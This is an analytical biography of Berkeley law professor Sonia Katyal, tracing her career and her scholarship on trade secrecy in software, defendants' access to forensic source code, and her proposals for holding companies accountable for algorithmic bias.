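# Sonia Katyal: career and work on intellectual property, civil rights and algorithms

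## Education, academic posts and advisory roles

Sonia Katyal is an American legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, School of Law, who studies how intellectual property, technology and civil rights affect one another. She came to artificial intelligence through property law. Companies that build automated decision systems often keep the source code (the instructions programmers write) secret, so a job applicant rejected by such a system has little means of finding out whether race or sex played a part. The Berkeley Center for Law & Technology's *2019-2020 Annual Bulletin* (2019) listed the link between trade secrets and algorithmic discrimination among Katyal's current projects.

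### From Brown to Fordham

Katyal received an A.B. from Brown University in 1993 and a J.D. from the University of Chicago Law School in 1998 (Berkeley Law, 2024). Her entry in Justia's lawyer directory, *Sonia Kumari Katyal*, misprints the J.D. date as 1988. Her interest in civil rights is older than her interest in intellectual property. At Brown, according to the Justia entry, she took honours in development studies, campaigned on human rights in East Timor, and was offered a fellowship for civil rights work when she graduated. At Chicago she was an editor of the law review and co-chaired the public service committee.

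Before she began teaching, Katyal clerked for Carlos Moreno, then a federal trial judge in Los Angeles and later a justice of the California Supreme Court, and for Dorothy Nelson of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western states. Law clerks research cases and help judges draft opinions. Katyal also worked on intellectual property litigation in the San Francisco office of the law firm Covington & Burling before teaching. These details come from *Sonia Katyal*, a profile from about 2016 on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society.

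She spent the next 13 years at Fordham Law School in New York, which puts her arrival in about 2002. She became associate dean for research and held the Joseph M. McLaughlin chair, which Fordham Law says honours a former dean of the school. Before moving to Berkeley, she worked on copyright enforcement as a form of surveillance, artists who use trademarks against advertisers, and the copyright and gender questions raised by fan-made works. She also wrote *Property Outlaws* (2010), a book about civil disobedience and innovation in property law, with Eduardo Peñalver. Reporters asked her to comment on the Patent Office's finding that the Redskins football trademark was disparaging, and for a story about who owns yoga.

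### Berkeley, and which title belongs to which year

Katyal joined Berkeley in fall 2015. The school found her through a national search by the Haas Institute for a Fair and Inclusive Society, a Berkeley research institute that was recruiting for a group of scholars on LGBTQ issues. She later chaired that group, according to a biography from the LGBTQ Bar. In an article on the new hires in the school's magazine, Berkeley Law (2015) quoted her on the two fields that drew her there: intellectual property, and gender and sexuality. She planned to teach gender and sexuality, trademark, property and international intellectual property. The article did not mention algorithms, but in it she asked why the law comes to protect some people and leaves others out. She took up much the same question in her later work on automated decisions.

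Online biographies give her a confusing variety of Berkeley titles, mostly because the organisations hosting them seldom update them. Dated documents put the titles in order, though they only show that she held a title by a certain year, not when she received it:

| Year | Title at Berkeley Law | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Chancellor's Professor of Law | Commerce Department announcement of an advisory board |
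| 2019 | Haas Distinguished Chair, while still Chancellor's Professor | Author's note to a law review article; bulletin of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology |
| 2022 | Associate Dean of Faculty Development and Research, with the Haas chair | Author's note to an essay |
| 2024 | Roger J. Traynor Distinguished Professor of Law | Berkeley Law's brochure of faculty scholarship |

Katyal's 2019 article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is her main proposal for making companies answer for algorithmic bias. She also wrote the 2022 essay *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

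Katyal's deanship had probably ended by 2024. Berkeley Law's brochure for that year lists a deanship for her colleague Jonathan Glater but none for her, so the format probably doesn't explain the omission. An undated profile, Luohan Academy's *Sonia Katyal*, lists both the Traynor chair and the deanship, which suggests that she held both for a time. Other profiles are clearly out of date. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Sonia K. Katyal* still lists the Haas chair and the deanship, and Gray Area's *Sonia Katyal* still lists her as "Chancellor's Professor".

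Nearly all of these biographies list Katyal as co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, a title that marks membership of a research group more than an administrative post. In 2019 the center had 17 faculty directors and an executive director, Jim Dempsey. A later bulletin from the center, *BCLT Faculty*, gives the number of faculty directors as 18 and identifies them as the full-time law faculty who work on technology.

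The center dates from 1994. It began with intellectual property, later added privacy, and by 2019 also worked on the fairness and transparency of AI systems. It designs courses, supports its directors' research, helps student groups and runs conferences, many with law firms as partners. In September 2018 it held a two-day workshop for legal academics, AI scientists and lawyers from technology companies. Its annual symposium in April 2019 covered how to govern machines in line with public policy.

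Some of this directly influenced Katyal's writing. In the author's note to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, she thanks several fellow directors, including Deirdre Mulligan, who co-led a Berkeley working group on algorithmic fairness and opacity, and Rebecca Wexler, who studies trade secrecy in criminal courts. She gives particular thanks to the privacy scholar Danielle Citron for comments at the 2017 Privacy Law Scholars Conference. The center organises the conference with George Washington University, and scholars criticise one another's drafts there.

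### Advisory roles and awards

Katyal's most prominent public appointment was to the Digital Economy Board of Advisors, which the U.S. Commerce Department set up in December 2015. Penny Pritzker, then Secretary of Commerce, named its 17 members in March 2016 for two-year terms. The board was to advise her through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy. Business dominated the membership. NTIA's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Penny Pritzker Announces Appointees* (2016) lists Microsoft's president Brad Smith, YouTube's chief executive Susan Wojcicki and senior executives from AT&T, Comcast and Lyft. Consumer Reports also had a seat, and Katyal was the only law professor.

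The board sent its recommendations to Pritzker on 15 December 2016, after six months of work in three groups. NTIA's *Opportunities Identified by Members of the Digital Economy Board of Advisors* (2016) summarises them:

- The group on jobs asked for better labour market statistics, changes to labour law, and attention to education, training and worker benefits.
- The group on measurement proposed tracking how far each sector had gone digital, what that did to things like search costs and supply chains, how it showed up in GDP and productivity, and which new areas were emerging.
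- The group on platforms wanted the department to help small and medium-sized firms use digital platforms, to attend to the flow of information across borders, and to look at connected industrial equipment.

Algorithmic discrimination is not among the headings. The summary credits working groups, not individuals, so none of the recommendations should be read as Katyal's own. The appointment is evidence of her standing in internet policy in 2016, but rather weak evidence of influence on AI policy. At the time of the report, a few weeks before a change of administration, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2016) was still reviewing the proposals. The board outlasted that change, at least on paper, as the department renewed the board's charter on 20 December 2017, according to NTIA's *Renewal of the Digital Economy Board of Advisors Charter* (2018).

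Katyal is also a Distinguished Fellow of the Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou that studies the social and economic effects of digital technology. The Chinese technology company Alibaba started it in June 2018, and its founding group of social scientists included seven Nobel laureates in economics. The academy describes itself as independent, but its address is in an Alibaba business park. This connection may matter to readers of Katyal's work on corporate responsibility, although such a fellowship is a looser tie than employment.

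She has been an affiliate scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Her remaining posts are in the arts, and they relate to her legal research, since much of her trademark scholarship concerns artists who borrow from advertising. The Yerba Buena Center for the Arts in San Francisco made her a fellow in 2016, in a group of artists, activists and scholars it asked to respond to the question "Can We Design Freedom?" She has also served on the board of Gray Area, a San Francisco organisation for art and technology. In 2008 she won a Warhol Foundation grant for *Contrabrand*, a book on art, advertising and intellectual property, and was the first law professor to receive one under that programme. The book was still forthcoming in 2019.

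Katyal has also twice won the Dukeminier Award, which a research centre at UCLA gives for the best legal scholarship on sexual orientation. She won a Yale prize for writing on cybercrime and received an honorable mention in the Association of American Law Schools' scholarly papers competition. According to the Luohan Academy, her article *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* was named one of the best intellectual property articles of 2019.

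### The law behind the work

Katyal's arguments depend on a few distinctions in American law that lawyers take for granted. These distinctions first matter in intellectual property, which consists of four bodies of law with different rules. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants.

Copyright protects original expression, including the text of the program's source code. It stops a rival from copying the code, but not from writing different code that does the same job, because copyright does not cover ideas or methods.

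A patent can cover a method that is new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person. The protection is stronger because even a rival who arrives at the same invention independently infringes, but it normally ends 20 years after filing. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention in the patent well enough for others in the field to make and use it.

Trademark law protects the name or logo by which buyers recognise whose product it is, and has little to do with how the program works. The usual test for infringement is whether consumers are likely to be confused. A mark can last as long as its owner keeps using it in trade.

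A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it or disclose it to the public, and the protection has no fixed end. However, the protection doesn't stop a competitor from working out the secret independently or taking apart a lawfully bought product to learn it. For the ranking program, the secret might be the source code, the factors it uses and the weight it gives to each, all of which a rejected applicant would want to see.

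The applicant's options for using that information depend on discrimination law, which recognises two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as the company would if it told its engineers to mark women down. Disparate impact covers a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. This could apply if the program marks down anyone with a gap in employment and, as a result, passes 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women.

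A disparate impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, proceeds in stages. The applicant first has to show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Each stage is hard to get through without data, which the employer or its software supplier usually has. Disparate treatment is even harder to prove when a program has learned its scoring rule from past hiring decisions, because there may be no instruction to discriminate.

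The applicant in this example has to rely on a statute because the Constitution mostly doesn't help against a private company. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny people equal protection of the laws or to take life, liberty or property without due process, which includes fair procedure. The Supreme Court held in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883) that the amendment restrains governments and not private persons, a rule lawyers call the state action requirement. Courts read the exceptions narrowly, including the one for private bodies that perform a function traditionally belonging to the government alone. Even against the state, the Court decided in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a constitutional claim of unequal treatment requires proof of discriminatory purpose, so disparate impact claims rest on statutes.

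The line between state and company is harder to draw when a government buys its software. If a parole board denies a prisoner parole partly because of a commercial risk score, the prisoner can demand fair procedure from the board. But the company that wrote the software owes the prisoner no constitutional duty, and it may treat the explanation for the score as a trade secret.

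## Intellectual property work, from protest to secret source code

In much of her research, Katyal asks when ownership of information limits the rights of people who don't own it. In her early articles the owners were record companies and advertisers, and the people affected were internet subscribers and artists. By 2019 she was writing about software companies and criminal defendants.

### File-sharers, billboards and squatters

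In *The New Surveillance* (2003), Katyal argued that copyright owners looking for music piracy had built a private system of surveillance, free of the limits that bind the police. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, was then trying to make Verizon name a subscriber it accused of sharing hundreds of songs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 let a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk without filing a lawsuit. A trial judge sided with the record companies in January 2003. An appeals court reversed the decision that December, but only because the statute didn't cover a company that merely carried its subscribers' traffic. Record companies could still get names if they sued first.

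*Semiotic Disobedience* (2006) is about artists who alter brands and advertisements without permission. Katyal argues that property law subsidises some speakers over others. When a company buys space on a billboard, the law protects both the structure and the trademark on it, but treats anyone who alters the billboard in reply as a vandal. For example, the Billboard Liberation Front, a San Francisco group that began in the late 1970s, reworded a radio station's billboard to mock Exxon after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989. By calling such acts disobedience, Katyal concedes that they are usually illegal, whatever their value as speech.

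Katyal and Eduardo Peñalver developed this interest in lawbreakers into a general theory in *Property Outlaws* (2010). They argue that property law has to be stable, but that stable rules stop meeting people's needs, and lawbreakers sometimes prompt change. Acquisitive outlaws take something they want to use, as squatters do. Expressive outlaws break a property rule in protest, like the Black students who sat at whites-only lunch counters in 1960 and refused to leave. Katyal and Peñalver also describe "altlaws", who act where the law is unclear and insist that what they are doing is legal. This is common in copyright because the limits of fair use (the right to copy for purposes such as criticism) are hard to know in advance.

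Disobedience is supposed to improve the law in two ways. It can move property to people who need it more when neither the market nor the legislature would. It also gives lawmakers some reason to think a rule is out of date when many people risk punishment to break it.

American squatters are a good example of both. In the early nineteenth century, settlers trespassed on federal land in the West by occupying it before the government had put it up for sale. There were too many to evict, and they had cleared and farmed the land. Congress forgave them piecemeal at first, and in 1841 it gave squatters a general right to buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price before the land went to auction. The Homestead Act of 1862 then offered free land to people who settled and worked it, so what had been trespass became a legal way to get a farm. The squatters' success is an awkward example, though, because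 it came at the expense of Native nations.

A 2003 dispute over leaked emails shows how an altlaw might work in copyright. Students at Swarthmore College posted emails in which employees of Diebold, a maker of voting machines, discussed flaws in its products. Diebold sent internet providers copyright notices demanding that they take the emails down. Two students and a provider sued, and in 2004 a federal court held that publishing the emails about technical problems was fair use and that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights. The students had taken a legal risk, and the decision gave later publishers of leaked documents a precedent.

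The theory is hard to apply in advance. Squatters and sit-in protesters look like reformers because the law later changed in their favor, but nobody can be sure at the time which trespassers the law will come to accept. Millions of people shared music files, and Congress responded by strengthening enforcement. The theory is more convincing as an argument for restraint in punishment than as a way to distinguish useful lawbreaking from the ordinary kind.

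Katyal doesn't always side with those who want freer access. In her work, whether openness is fair depends partly on who is asking for control and over whom. In *In Defense of Property* (2009), she, Kristen Carpenter and Angela Riley defended Indigenous peoples' claims to cultural property as a form of stewardship, which doesn't require legal title. *Technoheritage* (2017) examined digital copies of heritage, where control of a scan can matter as much as possession of the object. In 2016, for example, two artists released a 3D scan of the bust of Nefertiti, which a Berlin museum holds and many Egyptians want back. The scan gave the public access to the bust's shape but didn't settle who should have the original.

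### How source code stayed secret

Katyal (2019) begins *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* by explaining that most companies sell software only as object code, the ones and zeros a machine runs, which a compiler helps produce from the source code. A company can therefore sell millions of copies of a program without showing anyone its source code, whereas a novelist has to publish the words to make money from them.

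The Copyright Office began registering computer programs in the mid-1960s and at first required the full source code, as it would the text of a book. Few companies agreed to this, and the office issued only about 1,200 registrations between 1966 and 1978, mostly to large hardware makers, which earned more from machines than from programs. In 1989 the office adopted a rule that let applicants file just the first and last 25 pages with the trade secrets blacked out, so a company can now hold a copyright in code it has mostly not disclosed.

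Patents should make more information public, since the inventor has to describe the invention. The courts were slow to allow them for software. In 1972 the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method of converting numbers into binary form, and in 1981 it allowed one on a rubber-curing process that used a computer. An appeals court made software much easier to patent in 1998, and applications in the patent class for business methods rose from 1,320 that year to over 10,000 in 2008. The Supreme Court then tightened the rules again, most importantly in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), which held that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer is not enough for a patent. But Katyal points out that even in the boom years, an applicant could describe what a program did and keep its source code secret.

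Trade secrecy has much lighter requirements, and it covers a program's ideas as well as its text. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), a case about synthetic crystals, the Supreme Court saw little risk that trade secrecy would undermine the patent system. It reasoned that inventors with a patentable invention would want a patent, because a rival can lawfully work out a secret. Katyal argues that this reasoning fits source code poorly. A program may be obsolete before a patent is granted, the outcome of an application is uncertain after *Alice*, and recovering source code from object code was difficult and costly when she wrote.

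Katyal's simpler and better explanation for the reliance on secrecy is that neither copyright nor patent law has made companies show their code since the full-deposit rule ended, so they could keep it secret and still have the other protections. She also treats the narrowing of software patents as a major reason. That part of the history is weaker than the rest, because the companies she describes were keeping their code secret long before *Alice*, including when patents were easy to get.

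The paradox of the title is that secret code often comes from public sources and affects the public. Katyal cites evidence that more than two-thirds of companies mix freely available open source code into the programs they sell. In one breathalyser case, supposedly proprietary software turned out to consist of widely available open source code. Governments also use closed programs in decisions on parole, Medicaid and policing. Outsiders cannot check whether the code qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it, and the claim of secrecy makes it hard for them to see it.

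### The defendant who wants to read the code

The consequences are most serious in criminal trials. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California defendant wanted the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. California protects trade secrets in court unless secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice", and its courts require a defendant to show that the secret is relevant and necessary to the defence. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, had offered its methodology and mathematical model, and the appeals court thought that was enough. It also held that the Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses doesn't entitle a defendant to privileged information before trial.

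A defendant can also be denied source code because a private company holds it. In *State v. Kuhl* (2007), a Nebraska driver asked for the code behind a breath-alcohol score. The court refused because the manufacturer held it, and prosecutors only have to hand over what the state possesses or controls. Katyal describes at least one case in which law enforcement avoided taking possession of the code so that it wouldn't have to share it with the defence. Under the court's reasoning, a government can weaken a defendant's rights just by buying its forensic tools from a private supplier.

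These programs contain mistakes. Errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, materially changed the match statistics in more than 60 cases, and its developer now gives defence teams access to the code. A review of the Alcotest breath-testing device in New Jersey found that its code had disabled catastrophic error detection.

### The companies' case, and controlled disclosure

Companies still have good reasons not to publish their code. Cybergenetics cited a highly competitive market. A developer that can't count on a patent may have only secrecy to protect its investment, and a secret can't be restored once it gets out. Published code can also help attackers, an objection city officials raised in 2017 to a New York City bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of their automated systems. The council created a task force instead. Some companies argue that reading the code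 is unnecessary because an expert can run a program on known samples and count its errors. In 2017, though, TrueAllele's developer began offering defence experts limited access under protective orders, which are court orders restricting who may see evidence and how they may use it. Other motives for secrecy are harder to defend, such as hiding copied code or programmers' offensive comments.

Katyal accepts much of this and doesn't want all code published. She proposes "controlled disclosure", under which a court or legislature decides who sees the code, how much of it and when. The most persuasive argument for it comes from patent litigation, where judges routinely order companies to show source code to a rival's lawyers and experts. In a dispute involving Monsanto, one court limited access to counsel and expert consultants and required the material to stay password-protected, locked away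 when not in use, and on a computer that couldn't connect to the internet. It is hard to see why disclosure to a criminal defendant would be too risky if disclosure to a competitor is safe enough.

Other parts of the remedy apply before any dispute begins. Government buyers can require disclosure in their contracts. In Florida, the foundation that supplied a pretrial risk tool had to mark what it considered a trade secret or risk losing the right to object to disclosure. A company might also have to deposit code with state officials when the public interest is strong. For litigation, Katyal favours California's rule that a company suing over trade secrets must identify them with reasonable precision before it can demand evidence from the other side. She considers making companies choose between copyright, patent and trade secrecy, but doubts that it would work, partly because a full disclosure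 requirement might lead more of them to choose secrecy.

Controlled disclosure only helps if somebody can read the code, so a protective order is of little use to a defendant who can't afford an expert. With machine learning, source code also explains only part of a program's behaviour, which depends heavily on the data used to train it. Katyal acknowledges this second limit and leaves training data largely to later research.

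### Trade secrets and embarrassing facts

Katyal wrote *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) with Charles Tait Graves, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They ask which secrecy claims the law should accept at all. In their view, a proper claim concerns information a business developed to use in competition, and the typical defendant is a competitor or departing employee accused of taking it. They use the term "seclusion" for claims outside this setting, where the owner mainly wants to keep something from the public.

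They sort the public concerns these claims raise into three groups. Investigative concerns arise when a company withholds information from journalists or regulators, or sues a whistleblower for keeping files. Delegative concerns arise when a government hands a task to private technology and then can't or won't explain the result. Dignitary concerns arise in the workplace, for example when an employer claims that its diversity statistics or injury records are confidential.

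This distinction is useful but less clear than it sounds. Graves and Katyal open with the loans the US government made to businesses during the pandemic in 2020. The Treasury at first kept the borrowers' names secret, and companies argued that competitors could use the loan data to estimate salaries and poach staff. Graves and Katyal call this argument flimsy, and the government soon agreed to release information on loans above $150,000. But the companies had based their argument on competition, as almost any company can. The code behind a DNA program raises the opposite problem, because it may be a valid trade secret that a defendant still needs to see. For such cases Graves and Katyal fall back on weighing the public interest, which a judge could not do using the concept of "seclusion" alone.

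Christopher Buccafusco, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, praised it for bringing scattered research together. He wanted more on which causes of the expansion mattered most, and noted that the costs and benefits of the proposed reforms remained to be worked out. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) judged limits tailored to context to be the most viable path to reform for the foreseeable future, which is close to Katyal's conclusion.

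### Evidence from the courts

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) analysed lawsuits over AI and other automated systems to see how the party holding the evidence resists sharing it. They also surveyed all 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over source code. Courts, applying varying standards for scientific evidence, declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

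This supports Katyal's account of how hard the code is to get. But all 24 proceedings concern one product, and courts read one another's rulings, so the outcomes are hardly independent. The figure doesn't show how often courts refuse access to automated systems in general.

One exception is *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code. The defence could point to FST, a similar program New York City had used. An audit of FST's code had found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA data. The documentation didn't reveal this choice, which was later shown to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The *Pickett* court also noted that TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. The *Chubbs* court had relied largely on Perlin's evidence when it decided that the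 defence didn't need the code.

*Pickett* is good evidence for Katyal's view that a description of a method is no substitute for the program. It gives less reason for optimism about defendants getting access to the program, since the FST code was available only because a federal judge had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case. Cen and colleagues describe the usual position as a "Catch-22", in which people need information to justify a request for access and need access to get the information.

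Their study also suggests that reforming trade secret law wouldn't be enough. Besides invoking secrecy, companies argue that the other side hasn't shown a need for the evidence, or that the software played little part in the decision, so a court could reject the secrecy claim and still refuse access. Cen and colleagues therefore propose a three-part test for judges, based on relevance, proportionality and necessity. They add that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. An expert with enough computing power, user logs and permission to query a model may learn what is needed without seeing inside it. For many AI systems this is more promising than Katyal's focus on source code, provided that someone pays for the computing and the expert.

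Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give a reason to scrutinize secrecy claims. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on another's behalf but has interests of its own, as when a homeowner hires a builder who knows more about the work. Cofone and Strandburg treat those who build and use decision systems as agents of the public, to varying degrees. Such an agent may have a real trade secret and also use it to hide poor decisions. They cite Graves and Katyal on companies that label embarrassing information a trade secret, but they also take seriously the risks that competitors may free-ride on disclosed secrets and that applicants may learn to game a system, which makes its decisions worse.

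They propose disclosing information in stages, starting with error rates, which reveal little to a competitor or a would-be cheat. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 5% of creditworthy men and 15% of creditworthy women. The gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the lender would have to justify the gap or reveal more, such as the characteristics of the training data. This gives controlled disclosure a trigger it had lacked, one that doesn't depend on seeing the code first. But it suits a regulator better than a defendant, because a DNA program with an excellent overall error rate can still be wrong about one sample, and the person that sample implicates would still need a way to check it.

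## The 2019 proposal for holding companies to account for algorithmic bias

Most people turned down by a company's software don't know whether it treated them differently from anyone else. They are the subject of *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the UCLA Law Review in 2019 and on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026. Katyal's work on secrecy, by contrast, is mostly about people who know that a program has counted against them, such as defendants in DNA cases, who can at least ask for the code. In the 2019 paper, she proposes three remedies: codes of conduct, impact statements, and legal protection for employees who report problems. She calls this private accountability because it arises within or through companies and not only from state regulation.

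Katyal writes that government intervention would be much more effective than her proposal, but she saw little willingness in Congress or the state legislatures to act.

### How a program comes to discriminate

Katyal starts with a distinction from the researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker between data that was collected badly and data that accurately records an unfair world. If an industry has long promoted men over women, a program trained on its promotion records will predict better careers for men, even if every record is correct. Better collection fixes the first problem, but the second is harder because someone has to decide what the outcome ought to be.

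Training data can also include too few or too many members of a group. An international beauty contest judged by AI drew 6,000 entries, and nearly all of its 44 winners were white, mainly because the training data included too few people of colour. Overall accuracy can hide such failures, because a program that is wrong about every member of a group making up 15% of the population can still be 85% accurate.

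In policing, too much data about some neighbourhoods causes trouble. The program PredPol predicts crime from the type, place and time of past offences, with no information about race. But police detect more crime where they patrol more, so the program sends them back to the same neighbourhoods, and the new arrests seem to confirm the prediction.

Katyal's other main category is human error in attribution, prediction and preference, such as stereotyping or seeing only evidence that fits one's beliefs. This is the least convincing part of the article. She herself calls the list a "grab bag", and she seldom traces a particular bias through to a program's output. An exception is hiring, where employers have been 50% more likely to invite applicants with European American-sounding names to interview than those with African American-sounding ones, and a program that learns from those decisions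 will tend to repeat them.

Her worked example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it for managing offenders' cases, but judges came to use it in sentencing. Its questionnaire has 137 questions, including one on whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Northpointe won't reveal how much each answer counts, so reporters at ProPublica tested the results. They compared the scores of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with new charges over the next two years. Roughly 60% of those rated higher-risk reoffended, among both Black and white defendants. But the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as it did white defendants.

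Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows. In group A, 50 of 100 people reoffend. The program flags 50 people as likely to reoffend and is right about 30, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't, or 40%. In group B, 40 of 100 reoffend. The program flags 30 and is right about 18, so it wrongly flags 12 of the 60 who don't, or 20%. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are twice as likely to be flagged in group A. Katyal treats this difference in wrongful flags as grave bias. She doesn't settle which measure a fair program should meet, and her remedies leave that question open.

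An advertising experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker shows that discrimination doesn't require biased data. They ran a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology, and it appeared 20% more often to men, although women were more likely to click on it. Price was the likely reason, because women aged 25 to 34 are the most expensive audience to reach and the software favored cheaper views.

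### Why existing law falls short

Nobody in that experiment meant to exclude women, and a woman who never saw the advertisement would not have known to complain. The difficulty of detecting discrimination is part of all of Katyal's criticisms of existing law. When the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge in 2018 over Facebook job advertisements that employers could aim at men, its lawyer explained why plaintiffs were hard to find: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

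Antidiscrimination law can also penalise an attempt to correct bias. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who stood to gain promotion. To justify it, the city would have needed a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Katyal follows the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who infer that an employer may check a model for bias while designing it but risks liability if it corrects the model after hiring begins. This may overstate the risk. Pauline Kim, whom Katyal also cites, argues that employers can audit a model and change it for future applicants, who have no settled expectations to upset.

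American privacy law relies heavily on telling people what a company collects and getting their consent. That works poorly when the company infers a sensitive fact instead of collecting it. The retailer Target predicted from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant. Since it hadn't collected that information from anyone, it had no duty to notify her.

Since due process doesn't bind companies, Katyal looks with some envy at Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights against companies too. But its main protection covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can often avoid it by having a person take part. Courts in Germany and Austria had also interpreted similar earlier laws as letting companies shorten their explanations to protect trade secrets.

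### Codes of conduct

Professional bodies write the codes, and engineers and their employers agree to follow them. Katyal's fullest example comes from the Association for Computing Machinery, whose seven principles include awareness of bias, a way for people to challenge decisions, a description of where training data comes from, and records that an auditor can examine. The British Computer Society's code forbids members to discriminate in their professional work. Katyal also draws on the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and discloses that she belonged to its working group on algorithmic bias.

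A code of conduct might lead a company to disclose its data sources or explain its decisions to the people affected, but it seldom gives outsiders a right to the data sources or the explanation. Enforcement depends on conscience, reputation and any discipline that an employer or professional body chooses to impose. Katyal suggests that a certification scheme could develop, and concedes that codes work best when regulators take part. Software engineers also don't need a licence to write a hiring program, which makes them easier to replace than doctors, who answer to a licensing board.

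### The human impact statement

Under the second, more specific remedy, a company would assess in writing how an automated system may affect people, especially protected groups. The idea comes from environmental law, which requires American agencies to study the effects of major federal projects before going ahead. Katyal also borrows from the racial impact statements that some states prepare for proposed criminal laws, from the GDPR's data protection impact assessments, and from earlier proposals by Selbst, Marc Roark and a group of computer scientists.

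Before using the system, the company would:

- identify the populations it may affect and their race, sex, sexual orientation, national origin or other status;
- work out how uncertainty and statistical error affect each group;
- study whether the decisions will harm any of them;
- look for reasonable, less discriminatory alternatives, including different data or a different target for the program to predict;
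- describe each alternative in enough detail for a reviewer to compare them;
- name the version it prefers and explain the choice.

The company would then test the system again and consider further technical fixes. Katyal wants the company to commit to fair outcomes, not merely to completing the procedure. She also wants to separate the people who build the system from those who check it.

She bases that separation on the GDPR's distinction between a "controller" and those who process data, but the distinction doesn't suit her purpose well. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, so a company running its own hiring software is normally the controller and processes the data as well. The regulation's data protection officer, who has some guaranteed independence from management, is a better model for the internal watchdog Katyal has in mind.

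The company writes the statement, but the proposal is vague about who outside the company would get to read it. The GDPR doesn't require its assessments to be published, and Katyal notes criticism of this but doesn't clearly require publication herself. She also doesn't set a penalty for a poor statement. She accepts that a thorough statement could be slow and expensive to produce, and quotes Osagie Obasogie's warning that assessments can become "a mere procedural tool".

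### Employees and the trade secret exception

Whistleblowing is Katyal's answer to that warning. An employee may know what a company left out of its impact statement, but could be sued over trade secrets for taking the code to an outsider. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 strengthened companies' rights to bring such suits. It also protects employees from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or if they disclose it in a court filing made under seal. Employers have to mention this immunity in contracts that cover trade secrets.

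The exception protects only the person who speaks. An official still has to investigate, or a lawyer has to find a claim worth bringing. Katyal nevertheless sees several advantages in the exception. The secret stays out of competitors' hands, the informant understands the system better than an outside auditor would, and "violation of law" is broad enough to include breaches of consumer protection and privacy statutes as well as discrimination. She also expects some companies to behave better because an employee might report them.

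Most of her evidence concerns fraud. In one set of figures, employee tips led to nearly 40% of initial fraud detections, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This may not apply to bias, because people who commit fraud usually know it, while a team that has never compared its scores for men and women can produce biased ones without knowing. Katyal also cites experimental surveys of about 2,000 employees by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel. Employees who were strongly offended by misconduct needed no reward to report it, but rewards mattered more when the misconduct seemed minor. The 2016 act offers no reward, so employees might not report a skewed pass rate if they see it as a technical detail.

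Two of her examples also fit the statute badly. Christopher Wylie revealed to journalists how Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data, but the statute doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Volkswagen hid software that cheated on emissions tests for years, until outside researchers measured the cars on the road and exposed the gap between their test and road emissions. That case is at least as good an argument for independent testing as for protecting whistleblowers.

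Katyal acknowledges many of the limits. Source code alone may not be enough, as with controlled disclosure. The act doesn't cover disclosures to academics or campaign groups, and may not cover experts hired by a lawyer to examine the code. It also gives no immunity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. Courts won't let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow" of documents, as one judge put it. Worried companies may also respond by letting fewer people see the code.

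### A hiring tool under the three remedies

The program in the earlier example marks down gaps in employment and passes 60% of men but only 30% of women. Under a code of conduct, its engineers would be expected to look for bias and record where the training data came from. A conscientious engineer would compare the pass rates, but another might not and would probably face no consequences.

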